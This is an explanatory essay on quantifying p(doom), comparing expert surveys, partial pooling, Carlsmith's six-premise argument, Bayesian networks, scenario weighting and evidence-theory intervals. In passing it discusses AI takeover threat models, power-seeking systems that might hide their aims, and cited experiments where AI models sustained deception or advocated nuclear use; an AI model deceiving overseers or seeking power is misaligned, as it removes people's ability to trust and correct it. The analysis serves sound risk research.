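The interval for the average also assumes that the respondents are a random sample and that the wording doesn't matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to a self-selected audience at Harvard and got a mean of 50.5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the published report of the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how they were asked. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably underrepresents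 researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. Any of these could move the average by more than the 1.2 points allowed for sampling error.

### Partial pooling and shared bias

A hierarchical model can handle some of these differences between groups. Suppose a modeller wants the typical answer of each of several groups of researchers, and some groups are tiny. Averaging each group separately gives wild results for the tiny ones, while lumping everybody together hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group's estimate moves towards the overall average, and moves further the less data the group has. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own average is

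τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where n is the number of people in the group, σ is the standard deviation of answers within a group, and τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true averages. The rest of the weight goes to the overall average.

If τ is 1 logit, σ is 2 logits and the overall average is 5%, a group of four people with an average of 30% gets a weight of 50%, so its estimate is 13%. A group of a hundred people with the same average gets a weight of 96%, so its estimate is 28%.

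Kauk applied this kind of model to language models' answers. He asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question five times each, then fitted a multilevel regression in which every developer, and every language model within a developer, had its own starting level. The reliability of a model's answers from one run to the next was 0.54 for a single answer and 0.85 for the average of five. In the simplest version of partial pooling, the reliability is the weight given to the model's own answer, and the rest of the weight goes to the overall average. If the overall average is 10%, the best estimate of a model's usual answer is 15.4% when it answers 20% once and 18.5% when it averages 20% over five runs.

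This works well for finding out what a group of people, or a language model, tends to answer. Going from answers to the risk takes another level, which describes how the answers relate to the truth. A simple version writes each expert's logit as

yᵢ = θ + b + eᵢ.

Here θ is the logit that the best available evidence would support, b is a bias that all the experts share, and eᵢ is a personal error. Personal errors cancel out as more experts answer, but b doesn't. If β is the standard deviation of b, and σ now stands for the standard deviation of the personal errors, the average of n experts misses θ with a variance of

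β² + σ²/n.

With β at 1 and σ at 2, the standard deviation is 1.41 for four experts and 1.02 for a hundred, and it never falls below 1, however many experts there are. A million such experts tell us no more than five with independent errors. If their average were 10%, the 95% range for the risk would still be 1.5% to 44%.

Experts' estimates may share a bias because researchers read the same essays, hear the same colleagues and see the results of earlier surveys. They may also share gaps in what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Many experts' estimates may be too low if the idea is sound, because they don't know it well, while the safety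 researchers who build on it may all estimate too high if it is mistaken.

Kauk's language models are an extreme case. Their answers had a mean of 10.2% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Treating them as 241 independent experts would give a 95% interval for their average of 9.6% to 10.8%, which is far too narrow as a range for the risk itself. Kauk thinks the answers are probably not independent judgments, because the models learned from human writing, including earlier surveys. Of their explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Newer models' answers were also closer together than those of older models, but no higher or lower on average. If the spread of answers measured uncertainty, this would mean that the risk from AI had become much better understood by late 2026.

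### The MTAIR model

The interactive model in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has many of these levels. The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built it in Analytica, a program in which the modeller draws quantities as boxes and connects them with arrows.

The model's main inputs are six probabilities, one for each premise of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI, which it multiplies together. Users also choose a deadline, usually 2070, but the calculation ignores it, so users who pick a later date have to raise the probabilities themselves. One set of inputs in the article gives a 0.37% chance of catastrophe. Users can compare their result with those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, asked to comment on Carlsmith's report. Their median was 9.15%. Some reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the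 six-step breakdown. The fitted spread leaves out their views, so it probably understates the uncertainty about the model's structure.

To turn the reviewers' disagreement into a distribution, the model calculates the variance of the logits of their answers to each premise. It then gives each premise a logit-normal curve with that variance, centred on the reviewers' median. Finally, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing one random value from each of the six curves and multiplying the six values together. The resulting distribution puts 5% of the probability on a risk above 27%, but half on a risk below 1%.

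That last figure seems odd given the reviewers' median of 9.15%. Part of the gap arises because adding uncertainty changes the median of a product. The model also draws each premise independently, so it can combine one reviewer's optimism about alignment with another's pessimism about takeover, whereas real people tend to be more consistent. Suppose three reviewers answer two questions, and one says 10% to both, another 50% and the third 90%. Multiplying each reviewer's two answers gives 1%, 25% and 81%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 36%. Mixing their answers in all nine possible ways gives a median of 9% and a mean of 25%. MTAIR's modellers acknowledge that answers to the premises are probably correlated and that their model leaves this out.

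The model has a level above the six premises for doubts about the whole argument. Users can enter an outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out. The article suggests comparisons such as the record of past predictions of doom, the record of futurists in general, and the way new species have displaced old ones. Users decide how much risk these comparisons imply and how much weight they deserve. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so a weight of 3 on the detailed model makes it count three times as much. With those weights, if the detailed model gives 9% and the outside view 2%, the average is 7.25%. Participants in a workshop on the model thought the two should count equally, which would give 5.5%. The program shows both results and the combined probability.

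MTAIR's modellers included the outside view partly to make up for unknown faults in the detailed model, so it serves much the same purpose as the "all models are wrong" branch. But the formula in Ord and colleagues' paper uses the risk if the argument fails. The track record of similar arguments averages over those that failed and those that held up, so using it as the risk if the argument fails counts the sound arguments twice.

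The model also lets users put the reviewers' spread around their own answers. Its builders suggest that users may find this useful, and that anyone who has to make a decision can take the mean. But the spread comes from the reviewers' disagreement with one another, so it would be the same for a user who has studied a premise for years and one who guessed.

### How much the prior decides

Any Bayesian version of these models also needs priors for its top-level parameters, and these priors strongly affect the results when data are few. Suppose a sceptic and a pessimist both accept the answers of 1%, 10% and 25% as an unbiased sample of three experts, and both take 1.79 logits as the standard deviation of expert opinion. Before seeing the answers, the sceptic expects the centre of expert opinion to be near 0.1% and the pessimist expects it to be near 50%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5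 logits. After seeing them, the sceptic puts the centre at 1.8% and the pessimist puts it at 14.4%. With 300 answers that had the same average and spread, their estimates would be 6.6% and 6.8%.

The prior on the spread matters too. By the usual formula, three answers with a standard deviation of 1.79 logits are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.9 to 11. If the centre stays at 6.7%, a spread of 1 logit gives a mean of 9.5%, and a spread of 3 logits gives 22%. More answers would make the result depend less on this prior as well.

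Survey answers can't show how large the experts' shared bias is. If all the experts are wrong by the same amount, their answers look the same as they would if nobody were wrong, so the modeller has to choose β. With the 300 answers centred on 6.7%, setting β at 0.5 logits gives a 95% range for the risk of about 3% to 16%, while setting it at 2 gives about 0.1% to 78%. For p(doom), this looks like the most important prior in the model. Evidence about β would have to come from elsewhere, such as how far experts' averages have missed on similar questions in the past.

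### Two camps, very low answers and zeros

Most of these calculations assume that expert opinion forms a single bell curve in logits. Field's conclusion that AI experts fall into two camps is a reason to doubt this. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system.

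A single curve would be misleading if experts fell into two camps with different estimates. Suppose half of them cluster around 1% and half around 30%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 logits in each camp. A single bell curve with the same overall centre and spread would peak near 6% and put 29% of experts between 3% and 12%, when only about 7% are there. The means would be close, at 15.4% for the single curve and 16.6% for the two camps, so the error would be acceptable to someone who only wants the mean. But the curve would badly mislead a forecaster who wants to know what experts would think after learning which camp is right, because it places most of them close to a middle view already.

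Field infers the camps from correlations between experts' levels of agreement with different statements, but the same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a single line from relaxed to alarmed, with most of them near the middle. On a five-point scale, two equal camps at opposite ends would give a standard deviation of about 2. For the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, Field found a standard deviation of 1.19 and a mean near the midpoint. That rules out two equal camps at the extremes, but it is compatible with milder ones at 2 and 4. The clearest split is by profession. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on that statement, where 1 means strong disagreement, and academics averaged 3.27. A hierarchical model could represent this split by giving each profession its own centre.

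Very low answers cause more trouble. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk that included 88 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Their highest estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. That is a range of 25 logits, and a sample of 88 from a bell curve would usually cover such a range only if the curve's standard deviation were about 5 logits. A curve that wide, centred on the group's median of 0.38%, would also put roughly one in seven superforecasters above 50%. Because the curve is symmetrical in logits, widening it to fit a few extremely low answers would make it overstate the number of high ones.

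Some people in both the tournament and the 2023 survey answered exactly 0%, which has no logit. A modeller has to drop those answers or replace them with a small number, and the choice affects the result. Suppose 5% of answers are zeros and replacing each with 0.1% gives a centre of 5%. Replacing them with one in a million instead lowers the centre to 3.6%. The same change would lower the plain average of the answers by only 0.005 percentage points.

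## The case for separate estimates by scenario

A curve fitted to survey answers shows how far apart researchers are, but not what they disagree about. One researcher may say 30% because she expects superintelligence within five years, and another 3% because he expects it in fifty, even though they would agree on the danger at either date. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), and that each estimate mixes judgments about timelines, alignment, governance and the ways AI could fail. Estimating each scenario separately keeps these judgments apart until they are combined into an overall probability.

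The rule for combining them is the law of total probability. If the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ can't overlap, and between them cover every possible future, then

P(doom) = P(doom | S₁) P(S₁) + P(doom | S₂) P(S₂) + … + P(doom | Sₙ) P(Sₙ).

The low-risk and high-risk worlds were two scenarios, but the rule holds for any list that meets the two requirements. A list can meet them and still be useless, for example if a forecaster splits the future by whether a certain coin lands heads. A good list uses conditions that change the risk and that people can investigate now or watch for later.

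### Risk by date of arrival

Here is an invented example that splits the future by when human-level AI arrives. A forecaster puts 40% on arrival by the end of 2032, 40% on arrival between 2033 and 2050, and 20% on later or never. Thinking that an early arrival leaves less time to work on alignment, she puts the risk of doom by 2100 at 20%, 8% and 1% respectively. Her total is

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.080 + 0.032 + 0.002 = 0.114,

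or 11.4%. A colleague accepts all three risks but expects AI sooner, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and gets 14.5%. They disagree only about dates, and time will settle that. If human-level AI arrives by 2032, both should move to 20%. If 2033 begins without it, and they have learned nothing else, she drops to 5.7% and he drops to 6.3%. A third person who thought the risk was 11.4% whatever the date would start from the same total as the first forecaster and wouldn't move at all.

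Published forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* defines it as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and collects several forecasts, including 2027 from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2032 from the median user of the forecasting site Metaculus in April 2026, 2033 and 2040 from two older statistical models, and 2047 from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. These sources don't all use the same milestone, and the survey answers predate three years of rapid progress.

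A median of 2032 puts about half the weight on the early period. If the two later periods get 30% and 20%, the invented risks give a total p(doom) of 12.6%. With a median of 2047, the weights might be 15%, 38% and 47%, which give a total of 6.5%. Two people who disagree only about dates can therefore have p(doom) estimates that differ by about a factor of two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known decomposition follows the steps of an argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. Carlsmith asked whether they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave a credence for each of six premises, assuming all the earlier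 ones hold.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
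| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith found the third premise hard to judge. He expected a fully aligned system to be very difficult to build, but a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary testing would expose many problems before deployment. But a system might hide its aims, or a company might knowingly take the risk because its competitors were. For the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of the disempowerment of humanity. He still gave it 40%, because the world would be in serious trouble if the first four premises had already come true.

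Anyone who accepts these credences can also calculate how much their estimate should rise if some of the premises turn out to be true. If the first three did, the risk would be 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. If misaligned systems then did a trillion dollars of damage, it would be 38%. This is the strongest argument for the method, since someone given only the figure "5%" wouldn't know what to watch for. But some of the premises are hard to monitor. Nobody can directly observe that one kind of AI is "much harder" to build than another, and Carlsmith doubted that his premises were precise enough for a prediction market.

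He also put little trust in his overall estimate. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic probabilities for the premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The note gave a new total but no new credences for the premises, so the decomposition no longer helps readers see what changed his mind or where they disagree with him. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would double the product to 10.3%, and would mean that he had become much more pessimistic about alignment. Raising each of the first five premises by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, would also double the product, but would mean that he had become slightly more worried about nearly everything.

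### Four components, nested outcomes and eleven claims

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists nine sets of values for the four components of its formula. The sets roughly reproduce well-known people's estimates, which range from 0.01% to 95%. The economists chose the values themselves as illustrations, because they knew of no expert who had given estimates for the components. Three of the sets produce similar totals. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the formula.

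| Set of values | Arrival | Takeover | Misaligned | Resists correction | p(doom) | If transformative AI arrives | If AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds throughout | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 75% |
| Arrival certain, takeover unlikely | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| Takeover likely, alignment likely | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 19% |

Three people with these beliefs would sound similar today. If transformative AI arrived, the first person's p(doom) would double, while the others' would stay the same. If AI took over, the third person would be much less alarmed than the other two.

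Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates, set out in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, add the probabilities of different outcomes instead of multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from AI that humans build and 7 from even smarter AI that those systems build. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave 46% to his broadest category, that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years. That total combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for most humans dying from other causes, and 15 for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia.

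So "Christiano's p(doom)" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. Because the categories overlap, the chance of a takeover or mass death is 31%. Adding 22% and 20% gives 42%, which counts the 11 points for deadly takeovers twice. Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and should be read to about half a significant figure. The diagrams imply a little more precision than that, and their creator says the specific flows between outcomes are guesses.

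A longer chain comes from the podcaster Liron Shapira, who lists eleven claims, any one of which would stop the argument for doom if true, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that aligning a superintelligence is a tractable problem. In 2026 one forecaster estimated the probability that each claim was false, multiplied the results and got 42.2%. He then averaged this with superforecasters' median of 0.88%, giving their median 60% of the weight, and got 17.4%.

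The discount affected the forecaster's estimate more than the eleven claims did. A year earlier, he had started from 37.5% and applied a much harsher discount to reach 3.4%. The new discount would have turned that 37.5% into 15.5%, so changes in the claims account for only about 2 of the 14 points by which his estimate rose. He called the 60% weight largely arbitrary. Averaging in logits with the same weight would have given 4.9%. The superforecasters had also answered a different question, about the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

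### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics say that long chains of premises produce low totals almost automatically. Yudkowsky called this the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discussed three ways his own argument might commit it. People may fail to imagine a world where the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if some of the premises are false.

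Reluctance to assign high probabilities can by itself make the final estimate far too low. If each of ten steps should get 99%, the conclusion should get about 90%. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for a single step would give it at most 35%.

Carlsmith checked his estimate with a shorter version of the argument, which had three premises with credences of 65%, 35% and 20% and gave 4.6%. He also rewrote both versions as arguments that things would go well, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. He admitted that the agreement is only weak evidence, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His other reply seems stronger. Some events require many things to happen, and a person who estimates the conclusion directly can easily overlook how many, so a bias in multiplying premises doesn't show that estimating directly is better.

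The same arithmetic can also make the future look too dangerous. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes Google's April 2025 safety plan as one that works only if eight conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90% chance of holding, the plan has a 43% chance of working, and someone who equated its failure with doom would have a p(doom) of 57%. A defender of the plan could raise Carlsmith's three worries in reverse. The conditions might tend to hold together, 90% might be too low for some of them, and people might survive even if the plan failed.

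*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* therefore favours conditions that can be met in more than one way. If three independent safeguards each work half the time, the chance of success is 87.5% when any one of them is enough and 12.5% when all three are needed. The number of steps in an argument matters less than whether its author has considered, at each step, what else could lead to the same result.

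### Correlated steps and Bayesian networks

Multiplying the steps of an argument doesn't by itself assume that they are independent. It is always true that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The mistake is to use the plain probability of B where the formula needs the probability of B given A. Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each step towards doom has an 80% chance if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Each step on its own then has a 50% chance.

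| Steps needed for doom | Treating the steps as independent | Allowing for the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 13% |

The careless method halves the estimated risk with every extra step, but the correct estimate falls by only about a fifth with each step after the third, because if the first three steps have happened, alignment is almost certainly hard. With six steps, the careless method therefore understates the risk by a factor of eight.

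A Bayesian network is a general way to write down such dependence. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of the variables that point to it (its "parents"). The probability of any complete outcome is the product

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

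For the two-step case, the network has arrows from "alignment is hard" to both "someone deploys a misaligned AI" and "people can't regain control". Doom requires both of these events. The hard case contributes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 to its probability and the easy case contributes 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, for a total of 34%.

In a network, observing an effect also changes the probability of its cause. If someone deploys a misaligned AI, the probability that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%, by Bayes' rule. The probability that people can't regain control then rises from 50% to 68%, even though nobody has tried to regain it yet. A forecaster who had treated the steps as independent would still put that probability at 50%.

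The economists' decision tree and Carlsmith's six premises are simple networks in which every step depends on all the steps before it. They need few numbers because they stop at the first step that doesn't happen. A full probability table for six yes-or-no variables needs 63 numbers, while a network with one common cause and six effects needs 13.

A network needs fewer probabilities when it leaves out arrows, and every missing arrow is an assumption. The small network above has no arrow from deployment to regaining control, so using it means assuming that, for a given difficulty of alignment, people are equally likely to regain control whether or not a misaligned AI is deployed. But governments might respond to a public failure by imposing strict controls, and Carlsmith expected serious incidents to prompt such corrections. A modeller who agreed would have to add the arrow and guess how strong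 the effect was.

### Futures the list leaves out

The law of total probability requires a list that covers every future, but most decompositions follow only one route to doom. The talk *Will AI end everything?*, for example, focuses on bad AI agents taking control, and includes advice to consider other scenarios before settling on an overall guess. Carlsmith called the product of his probabilities a lower bound even for power-seeking AI. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases that broke one of his premises, such as a company building dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive. His estimate also excluded AI that gives the wrong people power, and misaligned AI that does fatal harm without seeking power.

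The omissions could matter more than anything inside the chain. Carlsmith's six premises all come true in only 5.1% of the probability, so the full risk is

0.051 + 0.949 × r,

where r is the average risk of doom across all the other futures. If r is 2%, the total is 7.0%. If r is 5%, it is 9.9%, nearly double the original figure.

The four-component formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* has a similar gap. It sets the risk to zero whenever AI doesn't take over, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. In the set of values that makes arrival certain and takeover unlikely, the chance of no takeover is 70%. A 5% risk in those futures would add 3.5 percentage points to the 20% estimate.

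Some of the missing routes don't involve a sudden disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits existential risk into outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe and outcomes that arrive without one, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. A forecaster who asks only how a catastrophe might happen, and whether people would recover, will miss the second kind. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a few people seizing democratic countries among its bad outcomes, alongside misaligned AI, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Such a seizure would count towards p(doom) only if it were permanent and about as bad as extinction, so the forecaster has to define doom before adding this scenario to the estimate.

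Adding more scenarios risks the opposite error, counting the same future twice. Kauk listed "malicious use" and an "AI race" as separate causes of doom. The first included people deliberately releasing uncontrolled AI agents, and the second included competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. If a terrorist group released a dangerous system that a company had rushed to build, both descriptions would fit. Suppose malicious use has a 6% chance of being involved in doom and a race has a 5% chance, with a 3% chance that both are. The chance of doom involving at least one of them is then 8%, but adding the two would give 11% because it counts the shared 3% twice.

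### When the order of events matters

A chain of conditional probabilities can include a deadline, as Carlsmith's does, but it doesn't show whether researchers solve alignment before or after a dangerous system appears. Suppose, with invented dates, that a catastrophe would come in 2045, 2055 or 2065 and a complete solution to alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, with all dates equally likely and the two events independent. A forecaster who compares only the medians, 2055 and 2060, would conclude that the solution always comes too late, but it comes first in three of the nine possible pairs. If that forecaster put the risk at 9%, counting those three cases would lower it to 6%.

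One attempt to rebuild Carlsmith's model along these lines produced a drop of about the same size. The modeller surveyed people interested in AI risk in 2022 and used their average probabilities for the steps. He ran thousands of simulations, drawing a date for each event from the survey answers and recording whether an out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment or some unrelated disaster came first. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% in the version without dates to 6.7%. Because the step probabilities stayed fixed, the change came from the structure of the model. Delaying the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk.

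The drop overstates how much safer humanity is. Part of it occurs because nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship sometimes comes first, and either would also be a disaster. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that cuts the risk to zero, and the modeller conceded that progress probably won't work like that.

There may also be some double counting. When Carlsmith gave 40% to alignment being much harder, he took into account that researchers had fifty years to make progress. If the survey respondents reasoned the same way, their probabilities already allowed for a solution arriving in time, and the race subtracts it again. The result is good evidence that a model's structure can matter as much as its individual numbers, but weaker evidence that 6.7% is the better estimate.

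### Conditions that people can change

Separate estimates are useful when a decision can affect which scenario occurs. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of political will. He put it at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. An observer can weight the estimates by the probability of each plan and calculate a total risk. A government deciding which plan to support should instead compare the risks under each plan, because its decision will change those probabilities.

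That comparison is only fair if the conditional risks measure what each policy would cause, and often they don't. In another invented example, the underlying danger is equally likely to be high or low. Governments impose strict rules 80% of the time when the danger is high and 20% of the time when it is low. The rules halve the risk in both cases, from 40% to 20% when the danger is high and from 4% to 2% when it is low.

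A forecaster who hears that governments have imposed the rules should put the risk at

0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164,

or 16.4%. Hearing that they have not, the forecaster should say 11.2%. The rules look harmful because governments mostly adopt them when there is something to fear. If a government committed itself to the rules in advance, whatever the danger turned out to be, the risk would be 11%, and if it ruled them out in advance, the risk would be 22%. All four numbers are correct, but only the last two can tell the government what to do.

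A condition also has to be clearly defined. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. But he called the no-effort condition seriously ambiguous, because companies would take some precautions just to make a working product, and it is unclear whether those count as effort.

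## The case for intervals: belief, plausibility and sets of probabilities

Hierarchical models and lists of scenarios need a weight for every branch, even those the forecaster knows almost nothing about. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues that most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability hides how much of it there is. He thinks a distribution is only a small improvement, because it usually assumes a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence doesn't justify.

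### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn's main example is a six-sided die. A player about to roll it has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6, because only one face certainly has one. A star is possible to degree 4/6, because two faces are certainly blank and the other four might have stars. A reasonable guess at the probability of a star is 1/3, because one of the three faces seen has one.

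Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief and the 4/6 Plausibility. Both terms come from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them, here 3/6, represents ignorance.

For the die, Belief and Plausibility are firm limits, because the chance of a star can't be below 1/6 or above 4/6 whatever the hidden faces show. To get 1/3, we have to assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face had an even chance of a star, the overall chance would be 2.5/6, or about 42%.

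AI is a harder case, because the player at least knows that the die has six faces. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can even list the relevant outcomes of frontier AI, let alone give them probabilities. According to Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, an extended version of evidence theory can express the fear of events that a person can't yet imagine, whereas probability theory has to work with the possibilities the person has in mind. (A hierarchical model can include a branch for "none of the above", but somebody has to make up its weight.)

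Experiments fill in some of the faces. Lohn mentions one in which AI models kept up a deception 85% of the time, and another in which they advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. These frequencies don't measure how society would respond to a deceptive AI, or how far leaders in a real crisis would defer to an AI's advice.

### Two ways to mean 25%

Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the expert's certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn a triplet into a probability, Lohn uses

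p = C / (C + N).

Ignorance doesn't appear in the formula, so very different triplets can give the same answer:

- [0.25, 0.75, 0] gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 25%.
- [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 25%.

An expert with the first triplet claims to have all the relevant knowledge, and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of only 25%. An expert with the second has almost no evidence either way, so the Plausibility is 99.7%. Officials who hear "25%" from both can't tell them apart. Lohn wants officials to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur and that it won't.

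The extra answers might also show where people disagree. Lohn points out that sceptical forecasters who say 0.1% and concerned ones who say 25% could have the same Belief, if the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned forecasters' were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked those forecasters for triplets.

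The formula is very sensitive to small changes when ignorance is high. If the expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] raised C to 0.002 and lowered I to match, the probability would jump from 25% to 40%, though probably no one could tell those two degrees of certainty apart. For someone who knows nothing, with a triplet of [0, 0, 1], the formula divides zero by zero.

### Combining experts who say 15% and 20%

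Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. To combine their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

If the remainders are ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Evidence theory treats each expert like a witness whose testimony may be worthless. The first expert's testimony has a 15% chance of establishing that catastrophe will happen, and the second's has a 20% chance; otherwise, the testimony is not evidence either way. If the experts are independent, the chance that both testimonies are worthless is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The combined Belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32, and the Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has offered any evidence against it.

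If the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one by each part of the other:

- Both experts support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both support no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictory 0.29 and divides the rest by 0.71, so the total is 1 again. Belief in catastrophe is then 0.03 / 0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance instead, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

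Lohn also tries a compromise in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable, multiplies C and N by 0.3, and assigns the rest to ignorance. The triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
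| Experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief falls from 0.32 to about 0.04 because "15%" changes from evidence for catastrophe to evidence against it. When the remainder counts as ignorance, each expert provides some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the combined Belief is higher than either expert's. When the remainder counts as certainty of no catastrophe, both experts lean heavily towards safety, and two independent opinions are stronger evidence than one.

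The 0.042 also has a prior hidden in it. It is what Bayes' rule gives if everyone started from even odds, so that an expert who now says 15% must have found evidence against doom. If everyone had started from 1%, an expert who now says 15% must have found strong evidence for it. The combined odds are the product of the two experts' odds divided by the odds they both started from:

(15/85 × 20/80) ÷ (1/99) = 4.4,

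or a probability of 81%. The same two estimates can therefore support a p(doom) of 4% or 81%, depending on a starting point that the triplets don't record.

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles and reached different conclusions, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling. With equal weights, this method takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two experts who are 30% reliable, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between their views. Logarithmic pooling seems the better choice for p(doom) because AI researchers share so much of their evidence.

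### The same triplets as beta distributions

Lohn is right that "25%" hides ignorance, but a beta distribution can also distinguish his two experts. Jøsang (2013) gives the exact translation in *Subjective Logic*. An opinion in his system has a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which correspond to C, N and I. It also has a base rate a, the probability a person would use without any evidence. The overall probability is b + a × u.

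If someone has made r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, then

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2),

and the matching distribution is Beta(r + 2a, s + 2(1 − a)). The number 2 is a convention. With a base rate of 50%, it makes the distribution uniform when there are no observations.

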